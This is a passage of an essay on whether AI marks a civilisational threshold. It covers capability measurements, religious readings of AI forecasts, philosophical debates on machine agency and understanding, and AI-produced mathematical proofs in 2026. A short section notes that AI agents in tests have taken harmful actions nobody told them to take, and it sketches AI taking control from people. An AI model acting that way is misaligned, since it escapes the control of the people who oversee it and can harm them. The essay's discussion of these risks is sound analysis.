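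The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use AI. They accept that a human partner adds almost nothing in chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. A strong counterexample is the prediction of protein structures, where accuracy had stalled at about 40 per cent before DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90. Mathematics is another, since AI systems have now proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Speed helps in both, but working a little faster would not have been enough for the mathematicians to find those proofs.

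Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, the reply cites a research institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters, with parity likely by mid-2027. Parity would be consistent with the prediction, which fails only if AI clearly outperforms human teams that have their own computer tools. On persuasion, the reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But people give up nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so that result hardly tests the prediction.

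### METR's measurements

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of how capable AI agents have become. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

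The rate at which time horizons grow is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a figure of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

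This growth doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's central prediction, because they never expected capabilities to stall. They wrote in 2025 that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing model or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. But the growth does count against their emphasis on unreliable agents. An agent that can do a three-day job even half the time is useful if its user can check the work, and much software work is easy to check.

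The gap is still wide when AI must succeed more than half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for AI in their own research with estimates based on METR's measure. For tasks that the AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is comparing real work with extrapolations, some of which go beyond anything METR measured, so the extrapolation may account for part of the gap.

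METR also found a difference between tasks that a computer can score and tasks that take judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Similarly, when Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about exams. But models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too, so a paper's rejection in 2026 is weak evidence of what models will be able to do in 2028.

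### The exception for self-improvement

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and this is the prediction that has aged worst. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who summarise this result in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027.

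The estimate is rough. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to its conclusions, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Doubling the speed of research with AI's help is also far from automating it completely. Still, it is hard to argue that self-improvement is remote, and Kapoor and colleagues now say they take it seriously and plan to measure progress towards it.

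Narayanan also argues that no advance in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because customers, regulators and managers would still have to adapt. This seems right about jobs, at least for some years. But it does little to answer Good or Chalmers, whose arguments concern how capable the machines become. A very capable system might do serious harm before most companies had learned to use it.

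### Adoption and productivity so far

AI adoption by ordinary businesses looks much more like electrification. According to a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. That is fast growth from a low level, and most firms were still not using it nearly three years after ChatGPT came out. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in 2026 that economic growth had been average and unemployment had stayed below 5 per cent. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to a meeting of historians, described people as taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

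Productivity is hard to measure even for one person. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. When METR tried to run a new version of the experiment, it had trouble finding a representative sample, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

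Average growth in 2026 fits the normal view, but most people who expect a sudden change in 2027 or 2028 would also have predicted it, so it does little to decide between them. The prediction that change will take decades could be disproved early, if productivity growth across the economy jumped within a few years and stayed high, but nobody will be able to confirm it before the 2040s. According to a participant in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, which would give an earlier test. Agents can now do many of the jobs such an assistant would need to do, so whether the test has been met depends largely on how often a user can have to correct an agent before it no longer counts as working.

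## The view that the threshold is a religious story in secular form

Some critics doubt the threshold view because it sounds like religion. People who expect AI to end the human era, or to begin a far better one, tell a story much like the Jewish and Christian account of the last days, in which a corrupt world ends in terror and a perfect one replaces it. Theologians call a doctrine of last things an eschatology. If the threshold view is an eschatology without God, people may believe it for reasons that have little to do with computers.

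### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

These critics draw on an older German dispute about whether the modern belief in progress is itself religious. The philosopher Karl Löwith's *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History* summarises the case he made at length in *Meaning in History* (1949). He argued that the Greeks saw history as a cycle. Polybius, the historian of Rome's rise, thought that constitutions change, disappear and return in a natural order. He admired the Roman general Scipio for saying, after Carthage fell, that Rome would one day meet the same end. The Hebrew prophets and the Christians after them saw history as a single journey towards a final goal.

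According to Löwith, modern thinkers removed God from the biblical view of history but kept the belief that history is moving towards a goal. In 1681 Bishop Bossuet published a history of the world under divine providence, starting with the creation. In 1756 Voltaire published a history that began where Bossuet's stopped. He put human reason in the place of providence, but still expected history to reach some kind of fulfilment. Löwith thought that only the Bible had given people this expectation. In that sense, he wrote, "we are still Jews and Christians", however little we think of ourselves that way.

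In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983, first published in German in 1966), Hans Blumenberg objected that this leaves the modern age with nothing of its own. "Secularisation" used to mean the seizure of church property, so anyone who applies the word to ideas should be able to identify what was taken and show that the Church owned it first. Blumenberg doubted that Löwith could. The Last Judgement breaks into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing. And by the time the idea of progress emerged, Christians looked to the last days with more dread than hope. Blumenberg traced the idea to other experiences, mostly of the seventeenth century. Scientists had found that a shared method let knowledge grow from one generation to the next, and writers had begun to deny that ancient literature was a model for all time.

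Blumenberg still had to explain why later philosophers turned this modest idea into a law of all history. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole means. When they stopped believing the Christian answer, they still felt obliged to give one, and they used the idea of progress to do so. He called this "reoccupation".

The concept is useful for assessing claims about AI. The claim that software will soon do most of a lawyer's work is modest in Blumenberg's sense, because people can check it against what lawyers and software do. That claim takes over the place of a religious doctrine when someone adds that evolution has been leading up to such software. The forecast may still be good even if the addition is baseless.

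### Hui on the eschatology of machines

The philosopher Yuk Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, applied this dispute to AI seven months after ChatGPT's release. Blumenberg had complained that talk of secularisation hides what is new about the modern age, and Hui thinks that picturing AI as bringing the end times likewise hides what is new about it. He thinks AI belongs to a new kind of machine, but that most people still imagine it as the old kind.

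The old kind of machine works like a watch, which stops if a single gear fails. The new kind is recursive, meaning that it feeds its own results back into itself. A learning program can pick out noise and failures and use them to make better decisions. Hui thinks the philosopher John Searle overlooked this in his 1980 argument about a man alone in a room who follows English instructions for answering notes in Chinese. Searle argued that the man could answer convincingly without understanding a word. Hui thinks this describes an eighteenth-century automaton, whereas today's machines have a basic, purely formal kind of reflection. Searle could reply that the man might also follow instructions for revising his instructions and still not know Chinese. But Hui mainly needs the weaker claim that recursive machines do things no clockwork could, which is clearly true.

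Hui takes from Simondon the idea that information machines have moved people out of the centre of production, though Simondon hoped people would return as coordinators. People who still place themselves at the centre tend to see a machine as an imitation human that will take their job. Hui thinks optimists and pessimists share this mistake, and he cites the effort to prove that a program can do the work of Bach or Picasso. Optimists hope machines will help them leave ordinary humanity behind, and pessimists expect machines to push humanity aside, so both foresee an apocalyptic end.

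Hui also accuses the technology industry of a "self-fulfilling prophecy of replacement". Companies announce that some job is obsolete, frightened workers ask which jobs are safe, universities train more engineers for the industry, and the engineers automate more jobs. He compares this cycle to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of an alcoholic, who treats each drink as a reason to have the next and may stop only after hitting bottom.

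This is probably Hui's best practical point, but a self-fulfilling prophecy still comes true. If talk of replacement leads companies to replace people, the forecast was right, even though the forecasters helped cause the result. In that case, Hui has shown that people could have chosen differently, but not that there is no threshold. His history also understates the resistance to earlier machines. He writes that people welcomed the relief when animals and then steam engines took over heavy work, but this was hardly true of the English machine-breakers.

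Hui ends with three proposals. First, he would prefer to suspend the habit of treating machines as imitation people, rather than pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months, as an open letter proposed in March 2023. He wants AI developed as a prosthesis that helps its users realise their potential, and here he refers to the economist Amartya Sen, who judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. Second, he wants people to stop mystifying machines and humanity and to study how real machines could fit into many different ways of life, so that a variety of species, ways of thinking and technologies survives. Third, he asks people to give up the apocalyptic view of history, which he also finds in Francis Fukuyama's thesis about the end of history, and to experiment with ethical ways of living with machines.

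The first proposal would make a good rule for designers, though it suits an artificial leg better than an AI agent, which can work on its own. The third is harder to accept, because giving up a frightening picture would not remove any real danger. Hui was confident that talk of a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, was still a myth. Yet his own account gives a reason to take it seriously, because AI that helps to design the next AI is a clear example of a recursive machine.

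### Apocalyptic AI

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: a feeling of not belonging in this world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope of a purified body to live in it. He found all three in popular books by robotics and AI researchers. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, the best known of these writers, complain that human bodies learn slowly and die. They expect superintelligent machines to transform the universe, and people to join them by copying their minds into computers. They also promise to bring back the dead as simulations. Early Christians expected Jesus to reign on earth for a thousand years before it was finally destroyed. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) see the influence of this two-stage ending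 in the belief that technology will create a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

People need not associate intelligent machines with the apocalypse. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, contrasts the United States with Japan, where people in the Shinto tradition see spiritual power in trees, rocks and manufactured things. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them and workers brought flowers. The two countries differ in much besides religion, so this is suggestive evidence at most. Geraci is mainly concerned with the influence of apocalyptic ideas about AI. He notes that a 2007 report by a committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity, and he argues that such ideas affect public funding whether or not they are accurate.

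Eight years later, in *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci did argue that the likeness to religion should make people doubt the forecasts, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. He conceded that Moravec and Kurzweil, unlike someone who dreams of doom, could point to measurable progress. But Kurzweil was then working on suggested replies for Google's email, which Geraci thought was a very long way from godlike machines.

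The two halves of the prophecy have since fared differently. AI systems now outperform experts at a growing number of intellectual tasks, but nobody has copied a human mind into a computer. Both halves resembled scripture, so the resemblance did not indicate which would fare better.

In an extract from a later book, which ThePrint published, Geraci explains that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are only eschatological, because they show the end of the world without the better world that believers expect to follow. By that standard, a plain warning that AI might kill everyone is not apocalyptic. The religious comparison therefore fits people who long for superintelligence better than people who only fear it, though many writers, including Bostrom, do some of both.

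### Gebru and Torres on whom the story serves

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the criticism its best-known political form in 2024. They argued that so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, because of seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and their initials spell TESCREAL. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres trace the movements back to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and describe utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". They argue that a company that says its product might save or destroy the world can present itself as humanity's guardian while escaping blame for exploiting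 workers, using up resources and releasing unsafe products. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute, adds that the movement to build AGI centralises power.

The argument from eugenics is a weak reason to reject forecasts about AI. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which medical researchers rightly still use. The label "TESCREAL" may also be too broad. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether it is informative. It covers both people racing to build AGI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* finds biblical language on both sides of that dispute. It likens Yudkowsky's halt to the force that holds back the end times in Christian tradition, while the investor Peter Thiel warns of an Antichrist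 who imposes regulation.

Gebru and Torres have a much better argument about testing, which doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a lift because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building AI for well-defined purposes, and many people who fear superintelligence would agree with them.

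In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether threshold talk draws attention from present harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That counts against the idea that the public can attend to only one danger at a time. It doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* addresses this kind of influence when it objects that the promise of AGI tilts debates about what AI is doing to society.

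### Two versions from 2026

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) finds six stages in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the trials are mass unemployment and upheaval, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to give a superintelligence the right goals. Thelot concludes that warnings of an AI apocalypse matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

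The stages also fit the story of the ozone layer. Industry was polluting the air, and in 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to phase out the gases in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The story doesn't end in utopia, but the other stages match well, and the chemists were right. Thelot's stages seem to describe almost any danger that people might avert, including an approaching asteroid, which is one of Thelot's own illustrations. The essay is stronger on the question of who would get a place in the promised paradise, which matters even if the forecasts are accurate.

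Sasha Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (September 2026), sees some of the same religious longing but argues that the religious picture makes people fear AI too little, not too much as Thelot thinks. Mudd applies Anders's Promethean gap to AI. People can easily picture the promised cures, abundance and life beyond Earth, but they have no image like the mushroom cloud for "loss of control over superintelligence". Those who see catastrophe as a possible passage to something greater may then think the worst danger is going too slowly.

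### What the origin of a belief can show

Tracing a belief about AI to the Book of Revelation would not show that the belief is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, and its origin in a daydream doesn't count against it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, finds "clear religious undertones" in talk of superintelligence, but thinks even people who consider the risk very unlikely should discuss it, because they may be wrong.

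The origins of a belief matter more when little else supports it. If people who grew up with stories of the last days would feel that the end was near whatever computers could do, their feeling is not evidence about computers. That is a good reason to distrust hunches about AI, including those of experts, and especially hunches that everything will change at once. It weakens the estimates that Cappelen and colleagues multiply together, since those are partly hunches. It weakens Good's argument about machines that design better machines much less, because anyone can examine the steps. It hardly affects METR's measurements, because whether an AI agent finishes a task doesn't depend on what its makers believe about the end of the world.

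The religious story might also explain why the threshold view persuades people who have never looked at the evidence. Geraci's comparison with Japan gives this psychological claim some support, but the explanation doesn't fit everyone. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had expected machines to need another 30 to 50 years or more to become cleverer than people, but no longer did. Recent progress in AI had changed his mind. The Chinese computer scientists Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the same statement about extinction as Hinton, though they could have picked up the idea from Western colleagues.

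Sceptics have origins and motives too. A company facing new rules has a reason to call its AI ordinary, and a scholar who has spent years on apocalyptic religion is likely to notice it everywhere. Critics can also repeat the story they reject. In *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, Griziotti (2026) dismisses tales of AI doom and salvation as oversimplified, but then says humanity is already in a catastrophe from which small deviations might still save the Earth.

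The continuity view also has ancient origins. According to Löwith, the Greek historians were convinced that future events would have the same character as past ones, which is roughly what people mean when they say that AI will be like electricity. The further claim that AI will make life steadily better over the coming decades expresses the belief in progress that Löwith traced to the Bible. If religious ancestry were a reason to reject a forecast, it would be a reason to reject that one too.

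## Whether AI is a tool or a new kind of agent

If nobody can reject a forecast about AI because of where its ideas came from, the argument has to be about AI itself. The threshold and continuity views first disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor think today's AI extends what people do, as a hammer, a steam engine and a telephone do. Most people who see AI as a threshold think it also acts as an agent.

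Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agent". Software companies use it for any program that carries out a task over many steps, while philosophers usually reserve it for something that acts for reasons. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* recommends that AI researchers use the word more strictly, for something that things can be "up to", in the way that adding salt to a soup is up to the cook and not the spoon.

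### Thermostats, companies and AI agents

An agent might have up to four properties. It shows goal-directed behaviour if it works towards a result and changes course when something gets in the way. It adapts if it changes how it works in response to what has happened. It understands if it grasps what its words and actions are about, and it is conscious if there is something it feels like to be it.

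| | Goal-directed behaviour | Adaptation | Understanding | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Through its staff | Probably only in its staff |
| AI agent | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Unknown |

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets too cold. If someone opens a window, it keeps the boiler running, because it can only switch the boiler on or off. The computer scientist John McCarthy was still willing to say that thermostats have beliefs, such as that the room is too cold.

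A company can get round far more obstacles. If a supplier goes bankrupt, it finds another. It can even reach decisions that most of its directors oppose. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if it would be both profitable and legal. One thinks it would be both, one thinks it would be profitable but illegal, and one thinks it would be legal but lose money. If they vote on each question separately, there is a majority for "profitable" and a majority for "legal", so the company builds a factory that two of the three are against. Christian List and Philip Pettit used puzzles of this kind in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that groups can be agents in their own right. But whatever a company understands, somebody in it understands, and until recently nearly everything it did passed through a person who could refuse. (The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness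 is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious. Few people have followed him.)

An early attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the pattern of the prime numbers, is a good test case for an AI agent. Anthropic describes how a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude, its language model, to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are AI agents working under its direction. They ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's proofs. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they found a new related result. Claude then had subagents look for counterexamples and search 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it. The staff member mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe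 in yourself".

This is goal-directed behaviour by any ordinary standard. Claude also adapted somewhat, changing its methods as results came in, although the numbers that make up a language model usually stay fixed until its developers retrain it.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it works within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". "Rigid" is a poor description of an agent that generates 650 approaches nobody gave it. They are right that the final goal came from outside, but a solicitor also works towards goals her clients set, and she is still an agent. A better way to distinguish her from current AI is that she has a life of her own and might drop a case for its sake.

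Others think it is a mistake to look for agency inside the machine. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. On that view, the agent in the Riemann case could be described as Claude together with the man, the company and its data centres. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, similarly objects that ChatGPT is not a free-standing system, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. This is a good reason to hold the firms responsible, but a weaker reason to deny that the system acts, since junior doctors act even though hospitals monitor and direct them.

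### Dreyfus on embodied skill

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers were wrong to assume that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts. Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger, thought that rules are mainly for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver changes when the engine sounds right and may not remember ever having had a rule.

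Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described a study of American air force instructors who taught pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. Psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes and found that the instructors didn't follow this order themselves. If experts don't work by rules, giving a computer more rules won't make it an expert. It would also need some sense of which facts matter in a situation. Dreyfus thought people have this sense because they have bodies and needs and grow up among other people.

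Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, which failed in situations its rules didn't cover. He took neural networks more seriously because they don't depend on rules written by programmers. But in 1992 he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had something like a human body. Language models are strong evidence against this. They have no bodies, yet they can usually tell which details of a tenant's complaint matter to a lawyer.

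A defender of Dreyfus might reply that the models got their sense of relevance second-hand, from text written by people with bodies. That is probably true, but it means that a system without a body can acquire the sense by learning from an enormous amount of text. Dreyfus's argument holds up better for manual skills, such as turning a frail patient in bed, because nurses have written down so little of what they know about it.

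### Searle's Chinese Room

Dreyfus thought that computers would fail at tasks that need understanding, but John Searle's argument applies even if they succeed at every task. Searle imagined a man in a room who doesn't understand Chinese but gives convincing answers in it by following an English rulebook and handling the characters only by their shape. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

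The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what a single character meant.

This answer relies on imagining what it would be like to be the man, which may be a bad guide. A language model of moderate size does roughly a hundred billion multiplications to produce one word. At one multiplication a second, the man would need more than 3,000 years per word. People have no reliable intuitions about what such a process would or wouldn't understand.

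In an experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that numbers inside the model recorded which pieces stood on which squares, and when they altered those numbers, the model proposed moves that suited the altered board. If understanding a game means keeping track of the position and using it to choose a move, the model had a little understanding. Searle would say that the model was still only shuffling symbols, but then he is asking for something beyond any ability, and it is hard to say what that could be other than conscious experience.

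Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulation of adding two numbers does add them, and a valid proof by a simulated mathematician is still a proof. When people only want the result, whether Searle is right makes no practical difference.

### Floridi and Esposito on success without understanding

Luciano Floridi agrees with Searle that AI understands nothing, and thinks this makes its success more remarkable. His *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that language models handle text extremely well without any intelligence. On his account, engineers have built systems that can act successfully without being intelligent. He considers these systems agents because they interact with their surroundings, work with some autonomy and change their own rules as they learn. This places AI somewhere between a person and a river, which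 changes its valley but can't learn from doing so.

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's arms also meet these three conditions. Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, which can explore and grasp with little direction from the brain. Hardly anyone thinks an arm is an agent in the way the octopus is. The example shows that meeting the conditions isn't enough to make AI the same kind of agent as an animal, though Floridi doesn't claim that it is.

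Floridi thinks the machines succeed because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. A driverless car does well on a road with white lines and satellite coverage, but badly on a farm track. Similarly, people spent years translating mathematical definitions and theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI agents that work in Lean can check whether a step is valid without asking anyone.

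The sociologist Esposito, in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, would drop the comparison with intelligence. She argues that programs do better now that "they have given up trying to become intelligent". Translation software, for example, improved when programmers stopped giving it grammar rules and had it look for patterns in texts that people had already translated. In her view, the machines have learned to take part in communication. She takes her definition of communication from Niklas Luhmann, who denied that two people must share a thought to communicate. Her article succeeds if it leads readers to thoughts of their own, which will differ from hers, and a program that has no thoughts can do the same.

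This is a good description of a person consulting a chatbot. It fits AI agents less well, because when thousands of them exchange messages for days, nobody reads or thinks about most of the messages. Esposito also concludes that the fear of machines rebelling is groundless, since machines have no desires. But in one of her own examples, a system asked to reduce workplace injuries might recommend closing every factory for good. If the system only gives advice, the manager can ignore it. If it can also operate the factories, it could close them without wanting anything in Esposito's sense.

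### Why Floridi's view can support a threshold

Floridi's theory of AI provides one of the better arguments for the threshold view, although he has dismissed fears of superintelligence as science fiction and is often cited against that view. According to Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he argues that AI is "a radically new kind of agency". Until now, anyone who wanted a contract drafted or a tumour diagnosed needed somebody who understood contracts or tumours, and that person could also notice that the contract was a swindle or that the scan belonged to another patient. If Floridi is right, people can now have the work done without that understanding.

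Effective action without understanding is very old. Natural selection produced the eye without foresight, and termites build ventilated mounds that no termite has planned. But natural selection takes many generations, and termites act this way only in a narrow range of tasks. AI would be new in doing so across law, medicine and science, as fast as conversation. Whether that makes AI an existential threshold for civilisation depends on how much people delegate to it.

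### What AI proved in 2026

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. This has been the standard reason for calling computers tools ever since. Mathematics is a good place to test it, because a new proof is either valid or not.

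The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the proof in 88 hours, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed it.

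It is debatable how much of this originated with the machines. Awan (2026) asks in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had just obtained similar results for related equations. Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that they were building on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

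The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. In one version, a host has *n* possible guests and a list of demands, each of which can be satisfied in any of three ways, such as "invite Anna, or leave out Ben, or invite Carla". The host wants to know whether any guest list satisfies every demand. Checking all the lists takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 guests. Researchers had found faster methods that reduced the base from 2 to about 1.3. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case is exponential, meaning that no method could ever bring the base below some number greater than 1.

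Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves the exponential time hypothesis. It gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, the number of variables, and which also counts the solutions. Anthropic states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", and that its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. At about the same time, OpenAI independently reported a similar result from its own internal model. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for years to argue that other problems were hard, so a program that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have got this wrong.

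There were other successes too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. One of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved in November with internal Claude models.

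Finding counterexamples can take more patience than insight, but they make up a minority of AI's mathematical results. OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies only 78 of them as counterexamples. In djbinder's wider count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

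Mathematicians who looked at the October results found new ideas in them as well as familiar ones. Roman Sauer, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own tricks in the solutions to two problems with no obvious connection, and called both solutions "deeply creative". Nobody had thought of using the trick on those problems, and much human originality also consists of applying a known idea somewhere new. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers.

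### Which sceptical claims survive

Lovelace may have been right about Babbage's engine, but her claim is no longer true of computers in general. It is also no longer plausible that language models only repeat their training text. Floridi never thought they did, though he observed in 2023 that they sometimes failed at elementary logic and simple mathematics. They may still make such mistakes occasionally, but the mistakes are now a poor guide to what they can do. The results also count against Dreyfus, who thought that identifying the essential features of a problem takes a kind of insight that rule-following machines lack and that people owe partly to their bodies.

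AI has had less chance to show that it can choose good questions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems that people had already thought worth solving. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to *Proofs and Prompts*, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures would be. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess. Chess has a fixed aim, whereas mathematicians keep deciding what they want to know. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that nobody can decide this well without understanding the subject. If Cohn is right, skill at choosing questions would be strong evidence that an AI system had some understanding, at least in the sense of an ability.

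Searle's argument does not depend on how well a machine performs, so a machine's proof does not refute it. Mathematics is also the field where lacking a body matters least. Nobody has seen or touched a prime number, so understanding numbers may consist entirely of grasping how they are related. A proof therefore shows little about whether a machine could understand hunger or grief, and nothing about whether it feels them.

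### Which threshold claims need more than capable action

The claim that AI could cause human extinction assumes only that AI can act capably. A virus can kill millions of people without understanding anything. The fear that AI will take control from people also doesn't depend on AI being conscious, since any system that pursues a goal well enough can get in their way. In tests, AI agents have already taken harmful actions that nobody told them to take. Gradual disempowerment requires even less, because employers and governments would replace people with AI as soon as it did the work better or more cheaply.

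Eisikovits's worry about judgement doesn't depend on machines understanding anything either. It becomes more serious if Floridi is right, because people who had stopped judging for themselves would be relying on systems that don't judge at all. Rees's claim that AI breaks the contrast between humans and machines could also be true if machines feel nothing.

Other claims do depend on AI having an inner life. Fischer compared AI to Hegel's slave, who comes to know himself through his work and frees himself. A machine without self-awareness could still push its master into second place, as Fischer fears, but it would not be someone who could be freed. Arendt's idea of plurality is that living among others is one of the basic conditions of human life. AI would change that condition profoundly if it added a new kind of conscious being to the world. If AI systems are not conscious, people will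 live among far more capable things than before, but AI will not add to the others they live among.

Whether machines are conscious matters most to people who would welcome them as humanity's successors, a possibility that Bostrom's definition of existential risk leaves open. A civilisation of machines could be a good outcome only if it were good for somebody. If none of the machines felt anything, it would be worth very little, however much its science and industry thrived. Nobody has a test that could show whether machines are conscious before people have to decide whether to accept them as successors.

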